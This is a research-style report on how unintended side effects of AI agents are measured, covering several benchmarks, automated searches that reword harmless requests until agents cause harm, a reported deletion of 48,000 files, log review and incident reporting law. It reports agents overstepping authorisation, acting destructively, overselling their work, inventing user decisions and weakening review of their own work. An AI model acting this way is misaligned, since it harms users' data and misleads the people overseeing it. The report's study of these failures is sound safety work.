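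On SABench's clear tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 145 runs and also failed the task in 85 of them. An ordinary task score would have marked those 85 runs as failures without revealing the unauthorised changes. The clear tasks therefore contain fewer hidden side effects than the headline result suggests, and the larger problem is that agents act on requests they should query.

Agents made a change without asking in 76.1% of runs when the possible targets belonged to one email thread or one recurring series, compared with 10.6% when the target stood largely alone. The paper treats this as an association because the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

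Ji and colleagues can say more about cause, because they vary the instruction and keep everything else the same. Their tasks come from DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running, and include deleting old branches of code, restarting a service and rolling back a release. They based each of the 69 task families on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then reworded the instruction along three axes:

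- intent clarity, with four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one with hints that the system is in live use;
- target certainty, with four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects;
- blast radius, with two levels, from a contained system to a shared one where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Ji and colleagues ran them on five pairings of a model with an agent program, with confirmation requests turned off.

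Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of runs, but the results match the introduction, which gives it as a share of "acted runs". With the agent program Codex and the model Codex-5.1-mini, for example, 15.5% of all scored runs were safe successes and 32.6% crossed a boundary. The agent therefore acted in 48.1% of runs, and 32.6 ÷ 48.1 is 67.8%. As a share of all scored runs, the range across the five combinations of agent program and model is 27.0–46.3%.

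| Change in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Actions that were safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest to vaguest intent | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Most to least certain target | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Contained to shared system | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

When "the old one" fits several objects and the checker accepts only one, an agent that guesses will usually be wrong, which makes the fall to 8.6% less surprising. It matters more that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with such ambiguous instructions. They were also almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread through a shared system as when it would stay contained, which is hard to defend as good judgement.

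Whether an agent asked a question depended partly on the software it ran in and partly on the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, but in 10.5% inside another agent program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it. Within OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%.

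How often agents exceeded the permitted scope also depended on what they were working on. They did so in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and between 14.4% and 37.6% in the seven other areas. Editing a shared routing rule or an alert setting, unlike deleting a single file, can affect services that the user never mentioned.

### Searching for harmless requests that lead to harm

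Test designers can think of only so many situations in which an AI agent might cause harm, so two groups of researchers have automated the search. Both start with an ordinary task and have one AI model reword it until the agent, another AI model, causes harm. The rewording may leave out a detail or give the agent more discretion, but it must not ask for the harm.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary desktop by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Its method, AutoElicit, has two stages. In the first, a model reads a harmless task and a description of what is on the computer, then proposes a plausible harm and a small change of wording that makes the harm more likely. Three other models score each proposal, for example on whether a real user might write the reworded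 instruction. This stage produced 361 reworded instructions from 66 tasks.

In the second stage, an agent carries out the reworded instruction. One model summarises what the agent did, and another judges whether it did anything harmful. If it didn't, a model revises the wording based on the attempt, and the models that check for realism must approve the new version before the agent tries again. The search stops when the agent is judged to have done something harmful, or after ten rounds.

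One of the resulting requests was to clean up "any untracked files and build artifacts" in a project, prepare it for production and upload the changes. Untracked files are files not yet in the project's version history. This project had no history, so every file was untracked. The agent recognised this, deleted them all anyway and uploaded an empty update. In another case, the user wanted to email students who owed tuition fees and include supporting finance documents "for context". The agent attached a record of every student's payment status.

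| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Each figure is the share of starting instructions for which the search found harm within ten rounds, not the chance of harm in a single run. GPT-5 revised the wording in all of these searches. The Opus figures come from a smaller random sample, with 60 instructions in each column.

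For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs, to show that the rewording was responsible for any later harm. Five harmless runs are fairly weak evidence for that. A task that caused harm in one run out of ten would pass the filter 59% of the time, and it would then have a 65% chance of causing harm at least once in ten further runs with the same wording. A fairer comparison would also run the original wording ten more times.

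Other results make it less likely that chance explains everything. Jones and colleagues tested 117 reworded instructions that people had confirmed led a Claude model to cause harm, running each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm at least once, so they evidently exploit weaknesses that many agents share.

The method depends on a model judge, which made a fair number of mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 79.5% of the runs they checked that it had labeled harmful, and on 98% of those it had labeled harmless. The judge did worse in one test of Claude 4.5 Opus, which used operating-system instructions that had led to especially severe harm with Haiku. It reported harm for 93.3% of these instructions, but people confirmed harm for only 56.7%.

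Chen and colleagues score agents with programs instead of a judge. They began with 200 scripting tasks that already had reliable tests of correctness. An agent first attempted the original task. A second model then studied the record of that attempt, made a small change to the instruction and wrote a program to detect a specific harm. The agent tried the new version without seeing the program. If the agent passed the old test and the new program detected the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the second model tried again, up to five times.

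The search used four agents, with two models writing the changes. It found a harmful success for 64.1% of agent-task pairs when one model wrote the changes and 70.6% when the other did, which gave 1,046 candidates. Two model judges scored the candidates on criteria such as whether the harm was unintended, and the 150 highest-scoring became VeriHarm-Bench. Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark.

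| Agent | Task accuracy | Harmful success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The four agents had almost perfect task scores, but on average they completed only 37.0% of the tasks without causing the harm in question.

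All 150 tasks are in the benchmark because they had already led some agent to do harm, so the 58.2% figure can't be taken as the rate at which coding agents cause harm in their work generally. The result shows that harmful success exists, that it persists in stronger models and that task scores miss it. The tasks in SABench and UnderSpecBench were not chosen on this basis, but they contain deliberate traps or vague wording, so they don't represent ordinary work either. Estimating a real-world rate requires a sample of what people actually ask agents to do.

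### Who decides what was authorised?

SABench's formula is exact, but a person has to write the authorised set, and reasonable people might write it differently. In one task much like the outage email, four of the 11 models answered a client's complaint and also commented on the linked ticket. Some offices would expect that comment.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* responds to this objection by recalculating the results under three more lenient policies.

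| Policy | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| Original authorised set | 15.2% |
| Also allow marking any email as read, and comments and status updates on authorised tickets | 15.2% |
| Also allow any extra change to an item the agent could already change | 13.3% |
| Count only changes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% |

The overall rate falls by half under the most lenient policy, but the ranking of the models changes much less. Its correlation with the original ranking is 0.83 under that policy and at least 0.96 under the other two. SABench is therefore better evidence of how models compare in overstepping than of how often any one model oversteps.

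The researchers also asked three people to judge 106 possible changes without seeing the checker's verdicts. A clear majority formed on 78 of them and agreed with the checker on 72, or 92.3%. In all six disagreements, the checker had flagged a change that the majority would have allowed, so it seems somewhat too strict, with no sign that it is too lenient. The 92.3% excludes the 28 changes without a clear majority. When those are included, a clear majority agreed with the checker on 72 of 106 changes, or 68%.

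The labels for ambiguous tasks are also open to dispute. Among the tasks where the reviewers reached a majority, they thought a question was necessary in 10 of the 13 labelled ambiguous and 8 of the 48 labelled clear. These labels matter a lot to the overall result because ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 337 runs with side effects.

SABench measures breaches of authorisation. A separate label records who could see an unauthorised change, but not how much damage it did. A test could instead count only harm, regardless of permission.

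Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a reason to track whether agents exceed their permissions, as well as whether they cause harm. They wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which an unauthorised action would directly damage safety or privacy in one task but not the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs where it would cause such damage and 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all 6,864 runs of the benchmark, agents overstepped in 19.2%, and more than a third of those cases came from tasks with no direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed them. Some of these cases are minor, but an agent that is no more careful when the stakes are higher may do something worse in another task.

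Judgments of harm can also be disputed. Chen and colleagues asked three people to review 25 of the 150 tasks in VeriHarm-Bench. A majority accepted 21 of them, or 84%, as realistic requests with an unintended harm and a correct test for it. If 16% of the whole benchmark were invalid, and every agent triggered the supposed harm in all of those tasks, harmful success on the valid tasks would still be about 50%. With only 25 tasks reviewed, however, the valid share could plausibly be as low as 65%, which would lower the figure to about 36% in the same worst case. The benchmark would still show a serious problem, but its percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

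### Effects that leave no trace in the test

Even with a perfect list of authorised changes, a checker would miss side effects that the test doesn't record. VeriHarm-Bench examines the sandbox after the agent has finished. If a script gave everyone access to a private folder and later restored the old setting, the final state would look normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. SABench would catch such a temporary change in a calendar because it logs every change.

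SABench does not count reading as a side effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for this quarter's target figure, which is somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. It changed nothing, so SABench's formula would give an empty set. Zhang and colleagues can detect such actions because they examine the whole record of the run, but for many of them they need a model judge. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs, but unlike a fixed rule, it may give a different answer when someone reruns it.

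Some actions look harmless in the log and are dangerous only because of the circumstances. Deleting untracked files is routine in most projects, but it was disastrous in one that had no version history. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) includes cases like this, in which the last action seems fine until the checker reconstructs the system's state. The paper concedes that these cases are hard partly because they were designed to be. A checker that compares actions with an authorised set can handle such cases only if whoever wrote the set also considered the circumstances.

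SABench's checker also misses epistemic side effects in the agent's final message, because it doesn't read that message. An agent could cancel the right meeting and then wrongly assure the user that everyone had been told.

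## Who notices a side effect once the system is in use?

No test covers every situation, so some side effects first appear in ordinary use. To notice one, somebody has to observe the change and recognise it as unwanted. The robot that scratches a wall may detect the scratch without recognising it as unwanted.

Language models have made the second step easier. Training on a vast amount of text has taught them about what people want, so an agent built on one hardly needs to be told that developers value their working files. But this knowledge doesn't help if the agent misidentifies the files it is deleting.

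### A deletion through 614 links

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The files were part of software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

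Antipov (2026) describes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* how the agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place and wrote another script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script should have removed the junctions without following them, but it followed them and deleted the contents of the developer's live project.

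The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The deletion also damaged the project's local history in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the data to restore them. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

The agent had permission to delete the mirror and instructions to spare the originals. It was mistaken about where the folders led, so another instruction to protect the originals might not have helped. Counting the files before deletion could have exposed the mistake, because the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the mirror held. Another agent similarly mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during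 routine backup*.

The evidence for the 48,000-file deletion is weaker than the number of news reports suggests, because the reports cited here all appear to rest on one developer's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* calls it an allegation from a since-deleted post. SC Media UK and InternetUA cite TechRadar, which also published Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

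### What agents report and what users catch

After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, and admitted, "I broke something." This was a better report than the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible, but it came too late to save the files. An agent can report a side effect only after discovering it, and its report may be inaccurate, as agents' reports were in more than a fifth of the coding breakdowns described earlier.

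Agents can also ask questions before acting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stopped work, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work an agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice of approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval. Such questions help when the agent is uncertain, but they are much less likely to prevent a mistake like the one with the junctions, where the agent was apparently confident about what it was deleting.

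Users can interrupt an agent when they see something wrong. Those who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

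Users often interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to side effects. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A count of interruptions therefore includes many harmless events and leaves out side effects the user didn't see.

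Users also have to react quickly. If the deletion script worked at a steady pace, it removed about 470 live files a second, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700. Long turns are also hard to monitor, because few people will watch an agent continuously for 45 minutes. By January 2026, about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than that.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody caught during the work. They were part of the reason OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But the person who suffers a side effect is often not the user. A pedestrian soaked by a self-driving car may not know which company wrote its software. Someone who receives a misdirected email will probably complain to the sender, and the company that trained the model may never hear about it.

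### Reviewing logs without reading them

A company can have a model judge review its logs for side effects that nobody reported. This raises a privacy problem, because the logs may contain customers' code, emails or medical records. Anthropic therefore has Claude label the data and lets its researchers study only the grouped results.

For one part of its study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The analysis worked as follows:

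1. Claude examined each tool call with the available context, such as the standing instructions and earlier conversation.
2. It scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning the harm that could result if something went wrong, and from 1 to 10 for autonomy.
3. The system grouped similar actions and calculated each group's average scores.
4. It removed groups that came from too few tool calls or too few customers.

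The last step protects customers whose unusual activity might identify them, but it also hides unusual side effects. If only one company's agent deletes files through Windows junctions, that behaviour may never appear in the results.

An average can hide a serious event in a large group. Suppose 99 routine deletions each receive a risk score of 2 and one disastrous deletion receives a 10. The group's average is (99 × 2 + 10) ÷ 100 = 2.08, almost the same as the 2 it would be if every deletion were routine. Counting by tool call can also hide the scale of an action, because a script that deletes 55,550 files may need only one call and so count as much as a call that changes a single line of code.

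Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. This figure is a poor measure of side effects, because it includes intended actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and leaves out unwanted changes that can be reversed. To identify side effects, the judge would need to compare what the agent did with what the user had authorised, and check what resulted.

Privacy rules also make the judge's mistakes harder to find. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but could not inspect the customer records behind them. It found that Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved when nobody was. The reported share of calls with a human in the loop, 73%, may therefore be too high. This matters because human involvement is one of the main safeguards against unnoticed effects.

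### Why the model provider sees only part of the system

Even a perfect judge could not find information that the provider never received. Suppose a software company uses Anthropic's model to build an office agent like the one that commented on a ticket without being asked. The company's own software carries out the tool calls, the ticket system is also the company's, and any colleague who objects to the comment works there.

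Anthropic can see the proposed tool call, but it may not know whether a person then reviewed it or whether the software ran it. For example, it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. Some of the riskiest activity in the sample appeared to come from security tests, so a log that looks dangerous might come from a test that could not hurt anyone.

Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. If an agent deletes a file in one request and discovers in a later one that somebody needed it, the record of the first request may look harmless. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it runs the product. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, so Anthropic can learn little from it about agents that manage calendars or answer customers.

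The company that builds the office agent can inspect its own accounts and talk to its staff, but it can't easily tell whether the same model causes the same trouble for other companies. Anthropic recommends developing ways to link requests while protecting privacy. That would help providers follow what an agent did, though they would still depend on customers to tell them which changes were unwanted.

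### Earlier searches for blind spots

Before language-model agents became common, researchers developed methods to find errors that a system could not detect in itself. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Its "unknown unknowns" are wrong answers that a classifier gives with high confidence, so checking only uncertain answers would miss them.

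In one example, the training photographs show black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier learns to tell the animals apart by colour, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. To find such mistakes, one algorithm sorts high-confidence answers into groups with similar features and confidence scores, then selects examples from different groups for a person to check. When the person finds errors in a group, the algorithm selects from that group more often, but it still samples the others in case they contain more errors. Balancing the use of what is already known against further exploration is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts.

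Suppose a classifier is confident that 1,000 photographs show cats, but 40 of them show white dogs. Someone who checks 50 at random would find two errors on average. If all 40 errors are in a group of 200 white animals, someone who checks 50 at random from that group would find ten on average. The algorithm would find somewhat fewer because it must first locate that group.

This advantage depends on errors clustering in ways that show up in the recorded features, and on a person being able to give the right answer. A person can usually recognise a dog in a photograph, but may be unable to tell from an agent's log whether a deletion destroyed something valuable. The privacy-preserving review also groups similar cases, but researchers can't open a suspicious case and check it, and this search doesn't work without that step.

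*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator that leaves out something important. For example, if a driving simulator has no ambulances, a car may treat an approaching ambulance like any other vehicle, because the two situations look identical to it even though they require different actions.

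A person gives feedback by demonstrating the task or correcting the agent. This feedback may conflict when different situations look the same to the agent. For example, continuing to drive is fine when the vehicle behind is a van but wrong when it is an ambulance. The method estimates how reliable the conflicting labels are and combines them. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations where nobody gave feedback, so that the agent can ask for help there.

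Some types of feedback reveal an agent's mistakes better than others. A skilled driver demonstrating a task may choose a different action from the agent even when both are acceptable, so a difference doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. Demonstrations may also avoid the situations in which the agent would make its worst mistakes. Corrections show more directly what the agent does wrong, but somebody has to watch it work. The method was tested on two simple video games, which are very different from the settings in which people would supervise a car or an office agent.

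Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) argued that finding errors that represent different weaknesses is more useful than finding many copies of one error. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) allowed for the human having blind spots too, and used predictions about the human's and the system's blind spots to decide which should be in control. For language-model agents, the closest successors are probably automated searches that reword harmless requests until an agent causes damage. These searches can create new situations instead of waiting for them to occur, but they often use a model as the judge, while the earlier methods relied on a person.

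### How incidents enter public collections

Public collections can show developers what has gone wrong with other companies' products. Oregon State University now hosts the repository of side effects that Saisubramanian and colleagues set up. Its entries come from news articles and research papers, according to Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*. Each entry records details such as the setting, side effect, place and date. Members of the public can also report cases through an online form, and the research team reviews each case before adding it.

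The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. This includes deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a fake video, but a harmless comment that an AI system posted on a ticket without authorisation would not normally qualify. The database takes public submissions, which editors review, and can group several news reports under one incident.

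Both collections depend on somebody making a case public. Journalists write about the deletion of 48,000 files followed by a memorable apology, but not about an agent quietly changing the wrong calendar entry. Companies may also keep incidents private to protect their customers or their reputation. People who don't know that an AI system was involved have no reason to submit the case.

More coverage doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. The reports about Claude Code repeated one developer's account, and a research survey placed the vacuum-cleaner accident in the wrong state. Collections of such reports are useful for finding examples to test, such as what an agent does with a junction, but having few cases of an effect in them doesn't show that the effect is rare.

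### What companies have to report by law

Governments require some companies to look for and report problems, mostly those involving severe harm. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) says reporting is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust.

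California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead cover frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. The table lists their main reporting rules alongside the EU's.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
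| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deceptive behaviour that raises such a risk | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act, including its reporting duty, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

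The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems in the first group already on the market by December 2027 will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

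The amendment did not postpone Article 73 in the same way. Digital Policy Alert lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in some regulated products. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Because the Article 73 duty concerns high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until those rules apply. When the Forum published its timeline in the summer of 2026, the Commission had not issued its final guidance on reporting. Guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

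*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shortens the reporting deadline to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem, but may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before informing the authorities. This rule could be hard to follow for a system that keeps adapting while in use, since an ordinary update might remove the behaviour that investigators need to study.

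The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they help little with side effects that nobody notices. Most side effects that are noticed would still fall below the thresholds. Neither the splashed pedestrian nor the unwanted ticket comment involves death, serious injury or major damage. The 48,000-file deletion might count as serious harm to property, but a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. A separate EU duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models could cover the model behind such an assistant, but it also applies only to serious incidents.

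The American thresholds are higher still. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lost software project would fall far below that threshold. Slow effects on millions of people would also be difficult to report, however large the total harm.

High reporting thresholds have a practical justification. If companies had to report every unauthorised calendar change, regulators would struggle to find the serious cases, and companies would have to disclose a lot about their customers. Article 72 is better suited to ordinary side effects because it requires continuous monitoring rather than a report on each event. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a monitoring plan that tracks task performance could miss the same side effects as a test that checks only whether the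 task succeeded.

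## How often do side effects happen, and how is the rate estimated?

The rate of side effects is the number of side effects divided by the amount of work in which they could have happened. Each rate applies to particular agents, users and tasks over a particular period. Public collections of incidents include only some of the side effects and don't record the total amount of work. For example, if newspapers report ten deletions by a coding agent that ran ten million sessions and two by another that ran one million, the second agent has twice as many reported deletions per session, despite having fewer in total.

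### One set of events, several rates

The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of a thousand. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, containing about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, from developers who work in public repositories and agreed to have their sessions logged. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 180 of these sessions had exactly one side effect each, that they belonged to 90 of 500 users, and that the average session lasted half an hour.

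| Denominator | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2,000,000 | 0.009% |
| User prompts | 229,000 | 0.08% |
| Sessions | 18,000 | 1% |
| Hours of work | 9,000 | 2 per 100 hours |
| Users | 500 | 18% affected at least once |

All five rates are correct. A company deciding whether people should approve each action may care most about the rate per call, while a customer probably wants to know the chance that a job goes wrong.

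Trends also depend on the denominator. An earlier release of *SWE-chat* had 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session, compared with about 111 in the larger release. If 1% of sessions had a side effect in both releases, the rate per call would have fallen by almost half. A company could report that as progress even though the share of sessions with side effects hadn't changed.

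The rate also depends on whether the numerator counts events or affected sessions. The 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions described earlier come to 78 per 100 sessions, but one session can contain several breakdowns, so the share of sessions with at least one could be much lower.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, based on an unusually large number of tool calls (998,481). This figure measures opportunities for lasting damage rather than side effects. Anthropic did not estimate what share of the irreversible actions was unwanted. If it were one in 100, irreversible side effects would make up 8 in every 100,000 calls.

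Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make many calls per job have more weight in the results. For example, a coding agent might make 100 reversible calls per job, while an email agent makes two, one to read a message and one to send an irreversible reply. If each does 1,000 jobs, about 1% of the calls are irreversible (1,000 of 102,000), but half of the jobs include an irreversible action. The rate per job could therefore be much higher than a figure like 0.8%, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking requests into sessions.

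Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and all the calls came from one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026. The figure could be quite different for agents that mostly handle payments or customer service.

### Misleading reports in coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, examines about 8,600 whole sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from coding agents that Transluce uses itself. One of its two categories is "overselling". An agent oversells if a reasonable user reading its messages would think the work was better, more complete or better checked than the transcript shows.

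Transluce counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false report, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one severe case, an agent's tool for questioning the developer was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the developer's choices, recorded them as decisions and saved the record for other agents to rely on. In a milder case, an agent listed a link as verified although the link was on a page behind a login, which the agent had no way to see.

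The model judge was Claude Opus 5. To develop its rubric, the researchers had one model write a draft, edited it by hand and tried it on 100 random sessions. They also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed each session marked severe. It wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

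The sceptic reviewed only severe verdicts, so it could remove false alarms but not find severe cases that the judge had missed. The rubric also tends to lower the count of severe cases, because it requires the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence is unclear.

The second category covers agents that weaken the review of their own work without permission.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
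|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Other overselling | 32.9% | 5.6% |
| Severe weakening of review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Other weakening of review | 12.8% | 0.7% |

Severe overselling was more than ten times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Differences in developers, tasks, models and instructions may all have contributed, but the study can't separate their effects. Its conclusion presents the SWE-chat rates as if they applied to all 8,600 sessions. The pooled rate of severe overselling is about 1.1%, but it depends on how many sessions came from each source.

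Overselling counts as an epistemic side effect when it leaves the user with a false belief. Weakening a review counts as a side effect when the agent makes a change the user didn't authorise, such as altering a project's settings. Merely skipping a required step is closer to a failure to follow instructions. Neither category covers the most familiar side effects, such as a deleted file that the agent reports honestly. The 1.8% is therefore an estimate for one kind of side effect in one population of developers.

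### What can nobody conclude from zero events?

A tester who sees no side effects in 3,000 sessions may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When a test finds no side effects, the rule of three sets an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on their rate, which is three divided by the number of sessions. For 3,000 sessions the limit is 0.1%, since a system with that rate would still produce 3,000 clean sessions about 5% of the time. In ten million sessions, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 side effects. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

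The rule assumes that each session is a fresh piece of evidence. Sessions from one user are often alike, because they involve the same project, instructions and habits. A common adjustment divides the number of sessions by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' sessions to 1 for identical outcomes. If 30 users contributed 100 sessions each and ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 3,000 sessions then provide about as much information as 504 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. With identical outcomes for each user, there would really be only 30 observations, and the limit would be 10%.

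Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review in Transluce's data (41) came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break. Without those 41 cases, the SWE-chat rate would drop from 1.9% to about 1.1%. It would be slightly higher if the user's sessions were also removed from the denominator.

Tests built from templates have a similar problem. UnderSpecBench's 2,208 prompts are rewordings of only 69 tasks, so they reveal less about new kinds of task than 2,208 unrelated requests would.

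### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Most large studies rely on a model judge, and when side effects are rare, even a few false alarms can overwhelm the real cases. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of real side effects that it flags, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of clean sessions that it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags. If θ is the true rate and *p* is the share of sessions that the judge flags, then

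*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the real cases that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 2% of sessions, the estimated true rate is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 sessions, about 127 would have a side effect, and the judge would catch 101 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,873 clean sessions, so almost half of its 200 flags would be wrong.

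If the specificity is 0.98 instead, the estimate is zero, because false alarms would account for all the flags. At 0.97 the estimate is negative, which means either the accuracy figures are wrong for these sessions or chance has distorted the sample.

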